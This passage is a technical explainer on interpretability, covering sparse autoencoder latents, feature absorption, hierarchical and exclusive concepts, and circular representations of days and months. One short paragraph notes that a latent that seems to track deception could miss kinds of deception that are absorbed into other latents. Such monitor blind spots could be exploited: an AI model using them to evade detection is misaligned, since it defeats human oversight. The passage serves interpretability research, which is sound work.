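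Steering is riskier because it can push activations to places that no text produces. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers a model that is predicting numbers drawn from a normal distribution, moving its activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predictions were far too spread out. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) similarly reports that steering between days of the week in a straight line gave less natural outputs than steering along a curve fitted to the activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that the rest of the network decodes an activation less reliably the further it is from the usual region.

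Unlike these experiments, the edits by Sakata and colleagues involve a hierarchy. In at least 33% of their attempts to move a place to another continent, the model favoured the new continent but still favoured the old country, as if Tokyo were in both Japan and Europe. Unusual inputs could cause similar contradictions without steering, and ordinary held-out text wouldn't reveal them.

Most language models rescale each activation to roughly a standard length before the next layer uses it, which can prevent such contradictions. Points of equal length form a sphere, and a half-space cuts off a round cap of that sphere. Two caps can be nested or disjoint even if the normals of their half-spaces aren't parallel. In the toy plane, "sparrow" and "trout" both have length $\sqrt{2}$. If we raise the thresholds for "bird" and "fish" to 1.5, "sparrow" still passes the test for "bird" and "trout" the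 test for "fish", but no point of that length passes both. Rescaling prevents contradictions only for readouts that act on rescaled activations and have high enough thresholds.

The half-space argument also depends on the space being flat. *Hyperbolic Embedding Inference for Structured Multi-Label Prediction* (Xiong, Cochez and colleagues, 2022) places labels in hyperbolic space, a curved space where many non-parallel boundaries never meet. One label's region can therefore contain another's or be entirely separate from it. The geometry doesn't guarantee that the regions match the known relations between labels, so the method adds training penalties for those that don't. On one genetics dataset, the paper's measure of violations was 0.92 with the penalties and 2.17 for a hyperbolic classifier without them. Readouts that take dot products with a language model's activations work in flat space,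 so they can't use this solution.

### Combining several readouts

In flat space, a concept can instead require a point to pass several readouts at once. For example, "animal" can keep the test $a \cdot x > 0.5$, while "bird" requires both that test and $w \cdot x > 0.5$, and "fish" requires both that test and $w \cdot x < -0.5$. Every bird or fish is then an animal, because both concepts include the animal test. Nothing is both a bird and a fish, because $w \cdot x$ cannot be both above $0.5$ and below $-0.5$. The point $3a$ is classified as an animal that is neither a bird nor a fish, and $-a + 3w$ is not classified as an animal.

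This also works for more than two children. Two crossing boundaries divide a space into four exclusive regions, and ten can divide a space with enough dimensions into 1,024. But each half-space then contains half of the concepts, which may have nothing else in common.

Zhang and colleagues prove when the latents of a ReLU SAE can pick out a concept in this way. Let $C$ be the set of activations to which the concept applies, and $D$ the rest of the data. A single latent can be active on all of $C$ and none of $D$ if and only if

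$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing,$$

where Conv stands for the convex hull and the bar adds any limit points, which makes no difference for a finite sample. In other words, no weighted average of members may coincide with a weighted average of non-members. The condition is necessary because a half-space that contains a set of points also contains all their weighted averages, and so does the other side of its boundary. It is sufficient because a boundary midway between the closest points of two separate hulls keeps them apart.

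If a concept can use several latents that must all be active, the condition is weaker:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing.$$

Now only one latent has to be off for each non-member, and different latents can exclude different non-members. The non-members can therefore surround the concept, but none can lie inside its hull.

Suppose the toy plane also contains "cat" at the point $a$, halfway between "sparrow" and "trout". No single latent can pick out "cat", because any half-space that contains it also contains at least one of the other two. Two latents can do it together. With a threshold of 0.5, the latent with direction $a + w$ activates on "sparrow" and "cat", and the latent with direction $a - w$ activates on "trout" and "cat", so only "cat" activates both. A researcher who looked at either latent alone would find an odd mixture of animals.

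The concept "lays eggs" is harder because it applies to the sparrow and the trout but not to the cat, which lies between them. The convex hull of the members contains a non-member, so no combination of latents that must all be active can represent the concept. A third dimension would solve this by letting the three animals form a triangle, as in the theory of Park et al. A single latent could then separate any one or two corners from the rest.

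These theorems state what a suitably chosen set of latents could do, but training may not find such a set. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on eight clusters of points in a plane and report the best of ten training runs. A single latent picked out a cluster at the edge with an F1 score of 1. At one level of sparsity, the best single latent for a cluster surrounded by others scored only 0.41, while seven latents together scored 0.89. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, they found that latents for nested labels were rarely nested themselves.

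The hull conditions also apply only to the data. Latents that separate a concept from every non-member in a sample may still accept large empty regions around it. They can match the concept over the whole space to any desired accuracy only if its region is convex, ignoring any part too small to affect the error. Even then, many latents may be necessary. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a smooth region in $r$ dimensions, $m$ latents can reduce the error in proportion to $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Halving this bound takes twice as many latents in three dimensions and 256 times as many in 17. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, although those for a single concept may vary along far fewer.

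### Concepts as lists of attributes

In Xiong's lattice hypothesis, a concept is also a combination of half-spaces, one for each attribute. In Xiong's toy example, doves fly, wolves hunt, eagles fly and hunt, and snakes hunt and swim. The meet of two concepts is their broadest common child, which requires the attributes of both. The meet of "flies" and "hunts" is "bird of prey", which includes eagles. The join of two concepts is their narrowest common parent, which keeps only the attributes they share. The join of "eagle" and "snake" is everything that hunts, including wolves, so a join can cover more than the two concepts combined.

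Real vectors don't separate so cleanly, so Xiong replaces yes-or-no membership with degrees. Each concept $A$ has a profile $\pi_A$, which lists the average dot product of its vectors with each attribute's direction, scaled so that the whole list has length one. The degree to which $A$ falls under $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Incl}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\, \sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}.$$

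Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the strength of an attribute in $A$ into a number between 0 and 1, and $\phi(x) = \log(1+e^x)$ gives more weight to attributes that are strong in $B$. Suppose there are only two attributes, flying and hunting. If "bird" has the profile (0.8, −0.6) and "eagle" has (0.71, 0.71), the score for eagles being birds is 0.67, and the score for birds being eagles is 0.52.

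The score indicates the direction of an is-a relation but isn't a test of containment. No entry in a unit-length profile can exceed 1, so no score can exceed $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73, even when a concept is compared with itself. The score also has no fixed relation to the half-spaces, since a concept can score fairly high while failing one of the parent's attributes if it is strong in the others.

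The graded versions of meet and join fit the definitions less well. For each attribute, Xiong takes the smaller of the two concepts' strengths for a meet and the larger for a join. This rule is standard for combining degrees of membership, but here it is applied to attributes, and a narrower concept should have more attributes. If "bird" is strong only in flying and "predator" only in hunting, their meet is strong in neither, whereas a bird of prey should be strong in both. Xiong reports that the method ranked the correct meets and joins from WordNet higher than the baselines did, but this mismatch makes it unclear how much the result supports the half-space model.

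The evidence for inclusion is better. Xiong tested plants, food and events as well as the animals and cognition described earlier. For food, the scores predicted WordNet's is-a relations with an F1 of about 75% in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B, compared with 56% and 51% for a baseline that used group averages. The method did worse than this baseline in one case, plants in Mistral-7B (57.1% against 60.5%). In LLaMA-3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did slightly better on animals, plants and food and much better on events and cognition.

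WordNet doesn't list attributes, so for all of these tests Xiong had GPT-4o choose them and decide which concepts have which. For animals alone, GPT-4o made more than 700,000 judgements, covering 100 attributes for each of 7,342 concepts. Recovering "lays eggs" from Gemma's vectors may therefore partly show that two models trained on similar text make similar judgements. The is-a relations come from WordNet, so they are a more independent check, though the method still predicts them using directions fitted to GPT-4o's labels.

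Under the hypothesis, concepts can require an attribute to be present but not to be absent, so they lack the opposed half-spaces that made "bird" and "fish" disjoint in the toy plane. Adding "has no gills" as a separate attribute, with the opposite direction to "has gills", would fix this, since birds and fish would then overlap at most on the boundary. But someone would have to choose which absences matter, and the number of attributes could double.

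### Competition between labels

Exclusion can also come from competition, as in softmax, where raising one concept's score lowers the probability of the others. "Bird" has the highest score wherever its score exceeds those of both "mammal" and "fish". Each pairwise comparison has a flat boundary that puts the regions for the two labels in opposite half-spaces. This works for any number of alternatives and requires only one vector for each.

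A single softmax over all labels goes too far, however, because it makes parents compete with their own children. In 2014, Deng, Ding and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Object Classification using Label Relation Graphs*, described this problem in image recognition. With separate classifiers, a program could label a picture as a husky but not a dog, or as both a dog and a cat. With a softmax, "husky" and "dog" excluded each other. Their solution was to list which labels include or exclude which others and give probability only to combinations that obey the list. If $s_i$ is the score of label $i$, the probability of a permitted combination $y$ is

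$$P(y) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_{i \in y} s_i\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\sum_{i \in y'} s_i\big)},$$

where $y'$ runs over all permitted combinations. For "animal", "bird" and "fish", these are no label, "animal" alone, "animal" with "bird", and "animal" with "fish". The table applies three methods to points in the toy plane, using each dot product minus its threshold as the score. Both the softmax and the method of Deng and colleagues also allow for "none of these".

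| Probability of animal / bird / fish | Separate readouts | One softmax | Permitted combinations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow, $a + w$ | 62% / 73% / 27% | 29% / 47% / 6% | 87% / 58% / 8% |
| $3a$ | 92% / 88% / 88% | 44% / 26% / 26% | 99% / 47% / 47% |
| $-a + 3w$ | 18% / 73% / 1% | 6% / 69% / 0% | 45% / 33% / 0% |

Only the last column satisfies both relations at every point. There, "animal" is always at least as probable as "bird", and the probabilities of "bird" and "fish" never add up to more than 100%. Separate readouts make "bird" more probable than "animal" even for the sparrow, although their yes-or-no answers about it are correct.

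*Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (2024) uses a simpler method for trees. It applies a softmax within each group of siblings to get the probability of each child given its parent, then multiplies these down the tree to get the overall probabilities. A child can therefore never be more probable than its parent, and the probabilities of siblings add up to their parent's. Unlike the method of Deng and colleagues, this one assigns no probability to an animal being of an unlisted kind. In both methods, the hierarchy comes from outside the network.

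A language model has this kind of competition at its output. Only one token can come next, so tokens exclude each other. If a concept is a set of tokens, as in the theory of Park et al., its probability is the sum of its tokens' probabilities. Since every bird word is also an animal word, an animal word is always at least as likely to come next as a bird word, regardless of the activation or the strength of the steering. But this guarantee covers only a single next-token prediction. The questions about Tokyo's country and continent were separate prompts with separate softmaxes, so nothing at the output forced the answers to agree.

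A top-K SAE keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring latents active. This limits how many latents can be active at once, but it doesn't make any particular pair exclusive when $k$ is greater than 1. If $k$ is 50, for example, the latents for "bird" and "fish" can be active together as long as both are among the top 50. If $k$ is 1, all latents exclude each other, including those for a parent concept and its children.

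With competition, the region where a latent is active also doesn't have to be a half-space. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three latents on a line, whose scores at position $x$ are 1, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$. If the top two stay on, the latent with the constant score is active at −2 and at 2 but not at 0, where both of the others score higher. Its active region has a gap, which is impossible for a half-space or an intersection of half-spaces. A single Top-K latent can therefore represent a concept that would take several ReLU latents, or that no combination of ReLU latents could isolate. In tests on ten classes of images and five levels of review ratings, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single Top-K latent. Which inputs activate such a latent depends on the whole dictionary, not just on the latent's own vector and threshold.

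## What sparse training does to hierarchies and exclusive categories

An SAE could represent a hierarchy with one latent for "animal" and another for the difference between birds and animals in general. Both would be active for a bird, but only the "animal" latent would be active for an animal of no particular kind. Park et al. recommend this kind of dictionary. They point out that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily, so an SAE may have trouble separating them, whereas the vector for "animal" and the difference vectors are orthogonal. But SAEs are trained to minimise a loss, and a different dictionary has a lower loss under the usual sparsity penalty.

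### Why merging a parent into its child is cheaper

Let $a$ and $w$ be orthogonal unit vectors, as in the toy plane. An animal of no particular kind has the activation $a$, and a bird has $a + w$. The table compares two dictionaries, each with two latents whose directions are unit vectors. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents' activations.

| Activation | With latents $a$ and $w$ | Total | With latents $a$ and $(a+w)/\sqrt{2}$ | Total |
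|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal, $a$ | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| bird, $a + w$ | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $w$ alone | 0 and 1 | 1 | no exact reconstruction | – |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the animal and the bird exactly, but the merged direction lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59 on every bird. It fails only on the last row, where $w$ occurs without $a$, because the merged direction always adds some of $a$ and latents can't subtract it. This case never occurs in a hierarchy, since every bird is an animal. If $w$ stood for something independent of $a$, such as being written in French, the case would be common and the errors would usually outweigh the reduction in penalty.

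With the merged dictionary, the animal latent has to be on for $a$ and off for $a + w$. The encoder vector $a - w$ achieves this, since its dot products with the two activations are 1 and 0. If fish also have a latent, and their activation is $a + v$ with $v$ orthogonal to both $a$ and $w$, the animal latent's encoder vector becomes $a - w - v$. As more kinds of animal get their own latents, the animal latent ends up firing only for the kinds without one. Researchers call this feature absorption. Absorption can't always be complete. If the fish activation is instead $a - w$, then $a$ lies between fish and birds, like "cat" in the earlier example, and the animal latent has to stay on for one of them.

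Training can reach the merged dictionary in small steps. Suppose the direction of the bird latent tilts from $w$ towards $w + \delta a$, scaled to length one. The animal latent then only has to supply $1 - \delta$, and the total for a bird is

$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}.$$

The total activation falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.62 at $\delta = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, while the reconstruction stays exact. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves a version in which the direction can grow longer as it tilts, so the total falls from 2 to 1. The right angle between Park et al.'s directions makes them easy to separate, but it also increases the saving from merging. If $a$ and $w$ were 60 degrees apart, the merged activation would have length 1.73, and merging would save only 0.27 instead of 0.59.

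Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with four orthogonal features, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then made one rare feature occur only with the common one, but as often as before. In an SAE trained on this data, the common feature's latent was off whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent had a direction that combined the two. Only the co-occurrence had changed, so the hierarchy must have caused the absorption.

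Less regular data led to partial absorption. A merged direction fixes the ratio between parent and child, so if the parent's strength varies, its own latent has to represent the remainder. With both features present, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.22 when both were at full strength and was off when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. Its activation was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. In another run, 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, and the parent's latent still fell to 0.67 when both were present.

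Training also rewards using fewer latents in SAEs without a sparsity penalty. A Top-K SAE has a fixed number of active latents per input, so if it represents a bird with one latent instead of two, it can use another for something else. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a variant that limits the average number of active latents across a batch.

A strong penalty can also do the reverse and replace the children with their parent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider an input on which $k$ children of the same parent are active. Each adds the parent's direction plus a difference of length $\alpha$. If every active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents for the children cost $k\lambda$. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ plus a squared error of $k\alpha^2$, since it leaves out all the differences. The parent latent is cheaper when

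$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ for two children and approaches $\alpha^2$ as their number grows. With only one child active, no penalty is high enough. The paper also calls this absorption, but here the children lose their latents, while in the study by Chanin and colleagues the parent's latent fails to activate on some examples of the parent category. Top-K SAEs trained on artificial data switched within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. Adding a parent's direction to the activations made the parent category more likely, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect, so we can't tell from this test which of the two a dictionary has stored.

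### The latent that skipped "short"

To find gaps in a latent, researchers need a concept whose members they know exactly. Chanin and colleagues used first letters, since every word has a definite one. A latent for the word "short" is a child of "starts with S", because "short" always starts with S. They gave the model Gemma-2-2B prompts that named the first letters of some example words and asked for the first letter of another, and took the activation at that last word. For each letter, they fitted a linear classifier to 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. They looked for the SAE latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the classifier's.

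One of the SAEs, for layer 3, had about 16,000 latents, of which 59 were active on an average token. One latent seemed to detect words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", even though the classifier recognised that word and the model could spell it. Instead, a latent that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word fired. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's, about a fifth of the S latent's cosine. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the S latent usually was on the words it detected, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

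The researchers then checked whether the model used this component. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much the correct letter's score changed relative to the average score of the other letters. Turning off the "short" latent changed this difference by more than 6, while turning off any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After they removed the classifier's direction from the "short" latent, turning it off had little effect. The information about the first letter had therefore reached the output through a latent that anyone would have labelled as representing the word "short".

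### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption, researchers have to distinguish it from ordinary feature splitting. Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of inputs. By their definition, splitting occurs when several narrow latents replace a broad one, together cover roughly the same inputs, and hardly overlap. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, for example, one latent fired on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L". This kind of splitting does little harm because the two latents together cover the letter and both are easy to find.

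Chanin and colleagues first collected all the latents that share a letter. They added latents to a classifier one at a time and counted each additional one as part of the split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent raised it by about 0.08. They then looked for words on which none of the collected latents fired, although the linear classifier still recognised the letter. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent had the largest effect on the output, exceeding the runner-up's by at least 1, and had a cosine above 0.025 with the linear classifier. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words whose letter the linear classifier correctly recognised.

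They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was higher when the dictionary was wider or fewer latents were active per token. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers. Absorption also occurred in ReLU SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and in both ReLU and Top-K SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. The effect of width fits the sparsity argument, since a larger dictionary has room for more latents for individual words, and each of these can absorb the feature for its word's first letter. Making a dictionary larger to capture more concepts can therefore make its general latents miss more of the cases they should cover.

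These rates are probably too low, because the measure leaves out words on which the letter's latent fires weakly and words on which several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first-letter information to the last token of the prompt, so changes at the word itself have little effect.

The study's absorption rates for first letters may not carry over to categories of meaning such as "animal". A word always determines its first letter, but such categories have unclear boundaries, and their words can have other senses. The toy experiments suggest that exceptions like these weaken absorption without eliminating it.

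### Latents as detectors

None of the SAEs had latents that recognised first letters as well as the linear classifier did. When an SAE had few active latents, its letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Letter latents in SAEs with many active latents missed fewer words but fired on many wrong ones. Average performance was best with roughly 25–50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second. The best number differed between letters, so no single setting would suit every concept.

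For a safety monitor, missed cases are often more serious than false alarms. A latent that seems to track deception could stay off for the kinds of deception that have their own latents, and the examples that activate it most strongly wouldn't reveal the gap. A linear classifier fitted to labelled examples avoids this problem because the information is still in the activation, but it only works for concepts that someone has thought to label.

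Gaps also affect interventions. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by turning off the latent for the true first letter and turning on the latent for another. On layers 7–9 this often had a large effect, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption may partly explain this, since turning off a latent that is already off does nothing. The edits also worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

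### A condition that every pair of latents must meet

The cost argument concerns one parent and one child, whereas Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition for a whole dictionary. The analysis leaves out the encoder and lets the latents take whatever non-negative activations minimise the loss. The condition is what must be true if no small change to these activations can reduce the loss further.

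Let $z_j$ be the activation of latent $j$, and define

$$u_j = \frac{z_j}{\mathrm{mean}(z_j)} - 1,$$

where the mean is over all inputs, including those on which the latent is off. This normalised activation is −1 when the latent is off and averages zero. Each input then gives a point $u$ with one coordinate per latent. For every latent $i$, the condition is

$$(-\cos\theta_{i1}, -\cos\theta_{i2}, \ldots) \in \mathrm{Conv}\{u : z_i = 0\},$$

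where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of latents $i$ and $j$. In words, take all the inputs on which latent $i$ is off and form the convex hull of their points. The negative cosines between latent $i$ and the others must lie inside it.

With two latents, the hull is an interval. If latent $j$ is sometimes off and sometimes strongly active while latent $i$ is off, the interval runs from −1 to beyond 1. It then contains every possible cosine, so the two latents can be at any angle to each other. But if $i$ is "animal" and $j$ is "bird", $j$ is always off when $i$ is off, and the interval shrinks to the single point −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, so the two latents have the same direction and are effectively one. An optimal latent is therefore never active only when another latent is.

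The tilting argument gives the same answer. If the parent and child directions have cosine $c$, a small tilt $\delta$ saves $\delta$ on the parent's latent and adds about $c\delta$ to the child's. The net saving is $(1 - c)\delta$, which is zero only if $c$ is 1.

Splitting and absorption both satisfy the condition by turning the hierarchy into exclusive categories. Splitting replaces a latent for "dog" with one for each breed. Absorption keeps the "dog" latent, but only for dogs whose breed has no latent, which amounts to splitting with an extra category for "other dogs". A dictionary without breed latents doesn't produce a clean parent either. Dorrell shows that if it has a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador", the "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two are orthogonal in the model. The parent vector that Park et al. describe is therefore hard to obtain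 from a sparse dictionary of any size.

### What splitting reveals about the model

An early study of SAEs found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, this latent split into latents for base64's digits, its letters and a few other cases. By Dorrell's result, an optimal dictionary would split the concept even if the model represented it perfectly, so the split doesn't show that the model lacks a general representation of base64.

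Suppose the model gives birds the activation $a + w$ and fish $a + v$, where $a$ is a direction shared by all animals. The SAE learns one latent for birds and one for fish. It would do the same if the activations were only $w$ and $v$. The same latents would be active in both cases, and only the angle between their directions would differ, with a cosine of 0.5 in the first case and zero in the second. Learning separate latents for birds and fish is therefore not evidence for or against a hierarchy in the model.

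Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition on web text like the SAE's training data. The same SAE produced 146 violations on activations from layer 4, and in each one a latent fired only while another was active. Computer code and French and German Wikipedia also produced violations. For instance, one latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". It hardly ever fired together with a latent for words like "as" in English, but in French it fired so widely that it was active on every token where that latent fired, an overlap that came from the unfamiliar text and not from meaning.

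The absence of violations on familiar text is weaker evidence than the 14 million pairs might suggest. A child's latent passes if its activation reaches $1 - c$ times its overall average on even one token where the parent's latent is off. That average is low for a latent that is usually off, so pairs that are nearly but not strictly hierarchical pass easily, as do partially absorbed pairs. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, and it describes an ideal dictionary without the limits of an encoder. The test does support the claim that strict inclusion between latents is rare where the theory predicts it should be.

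Researchers usually look for hierarchy in a dictionary using activation coverage, which treats one latent as the parent of another if it fires whenever the other does (*Tree SAE*, 2026). Absorption breaks this rule for the pairs it is meant to find. Coverage also tends to identify very frequently firing latents as parents of many unrelated ones. Later designs change the training objective to keep parents active.

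### Why exclusive categories survive

Exclusive categories do much better under the same condition. Suppose there are $K$ of them, that category $j$ applies to a share $q_j$ of inputs, and that none applies to a share $q_0$ greater than zero. Each category has its own latent. When latent $k$ is off, either all the latents are off or exactly one of the others is on, and Dorrell's condition reduces to

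$$\sum_{j \neq k} q_j\,(1 - \cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1.$$

If the directions are orthogonal, every cosine is zero and the left side is the share of inputs in the other categories, which is always below 1. An SAE can therefore keep separate latents for birds, fish and mammals if the model represents them in orthogonal directions. Positive cosines make the sum smaller. The simplex of Park et al. also meets the condition. The steps from a parent to $K$ evenly spaced children have pairwise cosines of $-1/(K-1)$, and if the children are equally likely, the sum is $1 - q_0$.

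Opposed directions are the difficult case. A model might place birds at 1 on a line, fish and mammals both at −1, and everything else at 0. An SAE with its offset at 0 would use a positive latent for birds and negative-pointing latents for fish and mammals, each with activation 1. If each category makes up a share $q$ of the inputs, the average sparsity penalty is $3q$. If the SAE instead moved its offset to −1, the penalty would be 0 for fish and mammals, 1 for inputs in none of the three categories, and 2 for birds. The average would be $q_0 + 2q$, where $q_0$ is the share of inputs in none of the categories. This is lower than $3q$ when $q_0$ is smaller than $q$. The SAE would then have a single latent that is off for fish and mammals, half active for inputs in none of the categories, and fully active for birds.

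With three equally likely categories, the two arrangements cost the same when $q_0$ and $q$ are both a quarter. In general, Dorrell shows that $K$ equally likely categories are stable under every possible geometry only if

$$q_0 \ge \frac{K - 2}{2(K - 1)}.$$

| Number of categories | Share of inputs on which none may apply, at minimum |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 100 | 49% |

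The requirement approaches one half as the number of categories grows. Kinds of animal meet it easily, since most tokens in ordinary text are unrelated to animals. Properties that every token has, such as part of speech, meet it less easily. If one of the categories always applies, even orthogonal latents are unstable, because the SAE can put its offset at one of the categories instead of at zero.

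### Antipodal pairs

The same reasoning explains why many latents that fire unusually often come in antipodal pairs, whose directions are almost exactly opposite. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports this pattern and scores each latent by how closely some other latent matches the opposite of both its encoder and decoder vectors, with 1 as a perfect match. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern appeared in JumpReLU and Top-K SAEs and in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

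Each of these pairs represents a single line, with one latent for each side of the offset. The pairs disappeared when the activation function allowed negative values.

Dorrell works out when one latent is enough. For a single quantity and a small penalty, the cost is close to the average distance from the offset, so the best offset is the median. If the quantity takes its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, that value is the median, and one latent can represent everything above it. Otherwise there are inputs on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents. It never needs a third, even if some inputs form a distant cluster, because one latent can cover everything on its side of the offset by varying its strength. This also explains the observation that dense latents are never active on more than half of the tokens, since at most half of the inputs can lie on any one side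 of a median.

In the ideal solution, the two latents never fire together. A researcher who labelled them separately could mistake them for exclusive categories, although the model represents one quantity that can be high or low.

### Exclusion is not recorded

An SAE can find one latent for birds and another for fish, but its dictionary does not record that an animal cannot be both. Someone who turns on both latents gets the sum of two directions, with no sign that the combination is impossible. An unusual activation can also turn on both.

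The angle between two latents' directions doesn't show whether they are mutually exclusive either. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measure how much two latents interfere by multiplying three quantities: the cosine between their directions, how often both are active, and the average product of their activations when they are. If two latents never fire together, the result is zero whatever the angle. The paper shows that, in a simplified SAE whose encoder and decoder share the same vectors, training pushes latents towards right angles only if they are active together. Experiments on Pythia-160m agreed with this. The directions for birds and fish can therefore overlap, and they probably will if both latents have absorbed the direction for "animal".

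That leaves counting how often latents fire together in a large sample of text. But latents may never fire together for quite different reasons.

| Latents that don't fire together | Relation between their concepts |
|---|---|
| "bird" and "fish" | Exclusion: no animal is both |
| "animal" and "bird", after full absorption | Inclusion: every bird is an animal |
| The two halves of an antipodal pair | Opposite ends of one quantity |
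| "sonnet" and "carburettor" | None: texts seldom mention both |

Co-occurrence counts can't distinguish these cases, and for rare latents they may not even establish that a pair never fires together. Two independent latents that are each active on one token in a thousand would both be active on about one token in a million. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, they would most likely never fire together, just like two mutually exclusive latents.

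## Circles, curves and other continuous structures

Latents for "Monday" and "Thursday" would rarely fire together, just like latents for "bird" and "fish". But the days also have a repeating order, and several language models represent them as points around a circle in that order. A dictionary can reconstruct all seven points with a separate latent for each day, but no single latent shows that the days form a circle.

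### When a feature needs two dimensions

A circle takes up two dimensions, but so does a plot of any two unrelated features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) therefore defines when a feature is more than a set of smaller ones. In this definition, a feature assigns each input a point in one or more dimensions. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that either are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, or never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, could be independent parts of a location. Mutually exclusive categories, such as dog breeds with one direction each or the mammals, birds and fish at the corners of Park et al.'s triangle, never occur together, so they reduce to one-dimensional features.

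A circle doesn't reduce in either way. However we choose the axes, fixing the first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second, so the coordinates aren't independent. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so no large part of the circle lies in a single dimension.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each condition. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a narrow straight band. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.48. Seven equally common days at the corners of a regular heptagon would have a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29, so the real points are less regular than the ideal shape.

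Engels and colleagues found the circles by clustering SAE latents. If only two latents spanned the plane of a circle, both would have to be active at almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. They therefore expected an SAE to learn many latents pointing at different parts of the circle, with neighbouring latents pointing in similar directions. They grouped latents by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions of greatest variance. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the group for days of the week ranked 9th by the two indices combined, the group for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the group for months 28th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The direction of greatest variance usually corresponded to how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape resembles a cone. Engels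 and colleagues found few other groups they could interpret, and don't know whether such features are rare or the method fails to find them.

### Adding days by rotation

Put Monday at the point (1, 0) and space the other days evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart.

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.62, 0.78) | (−0.22, 0.97) | (−0.90, 0.43) | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−0.22, −0.97) | (0.62, −0.78) |

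Adding two days is a rotation by 102.9 degrees, which is multiplication by the matrix

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} -0.22 & -0.97 \\ 0.97 & -0.22 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, rotating by two sevenths of a turn takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday. Adding a fixed vector can't do this. If adding a vector $v$ always moved the activation one day ahead, adding it seven times would return the activation to the start, so $7v = 0$ and $v$ is zero. A linear map in one dimension can't do it either, because it can only stretch, flip and shift the line, and no combination of these takes seven points through a cycle. With seven separate directions, one for each day, a linear map could move the activation from each direction to the next. But this uses seven dimensions instead of two, and all the days would be equally far apart.

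Engels and colleagues tested whether models use their circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months correctly, while Mistral 7B got 31 right about days and 125 about months. GPT-2 did no better than chance, although it also has the circles.

They then moved the day to another position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. For points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The intervention also worked in the plane they had found by clustering latents. In layer 8 of Mistral, it put the intended answer ahead of the original one by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.6 for a plane fitted to the task.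 In layer 6, the clustered plane still gave a lead of 2.3, while the plane fitted on layer 8 no longer worked. Intermediate times also fell between the days, with "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday.

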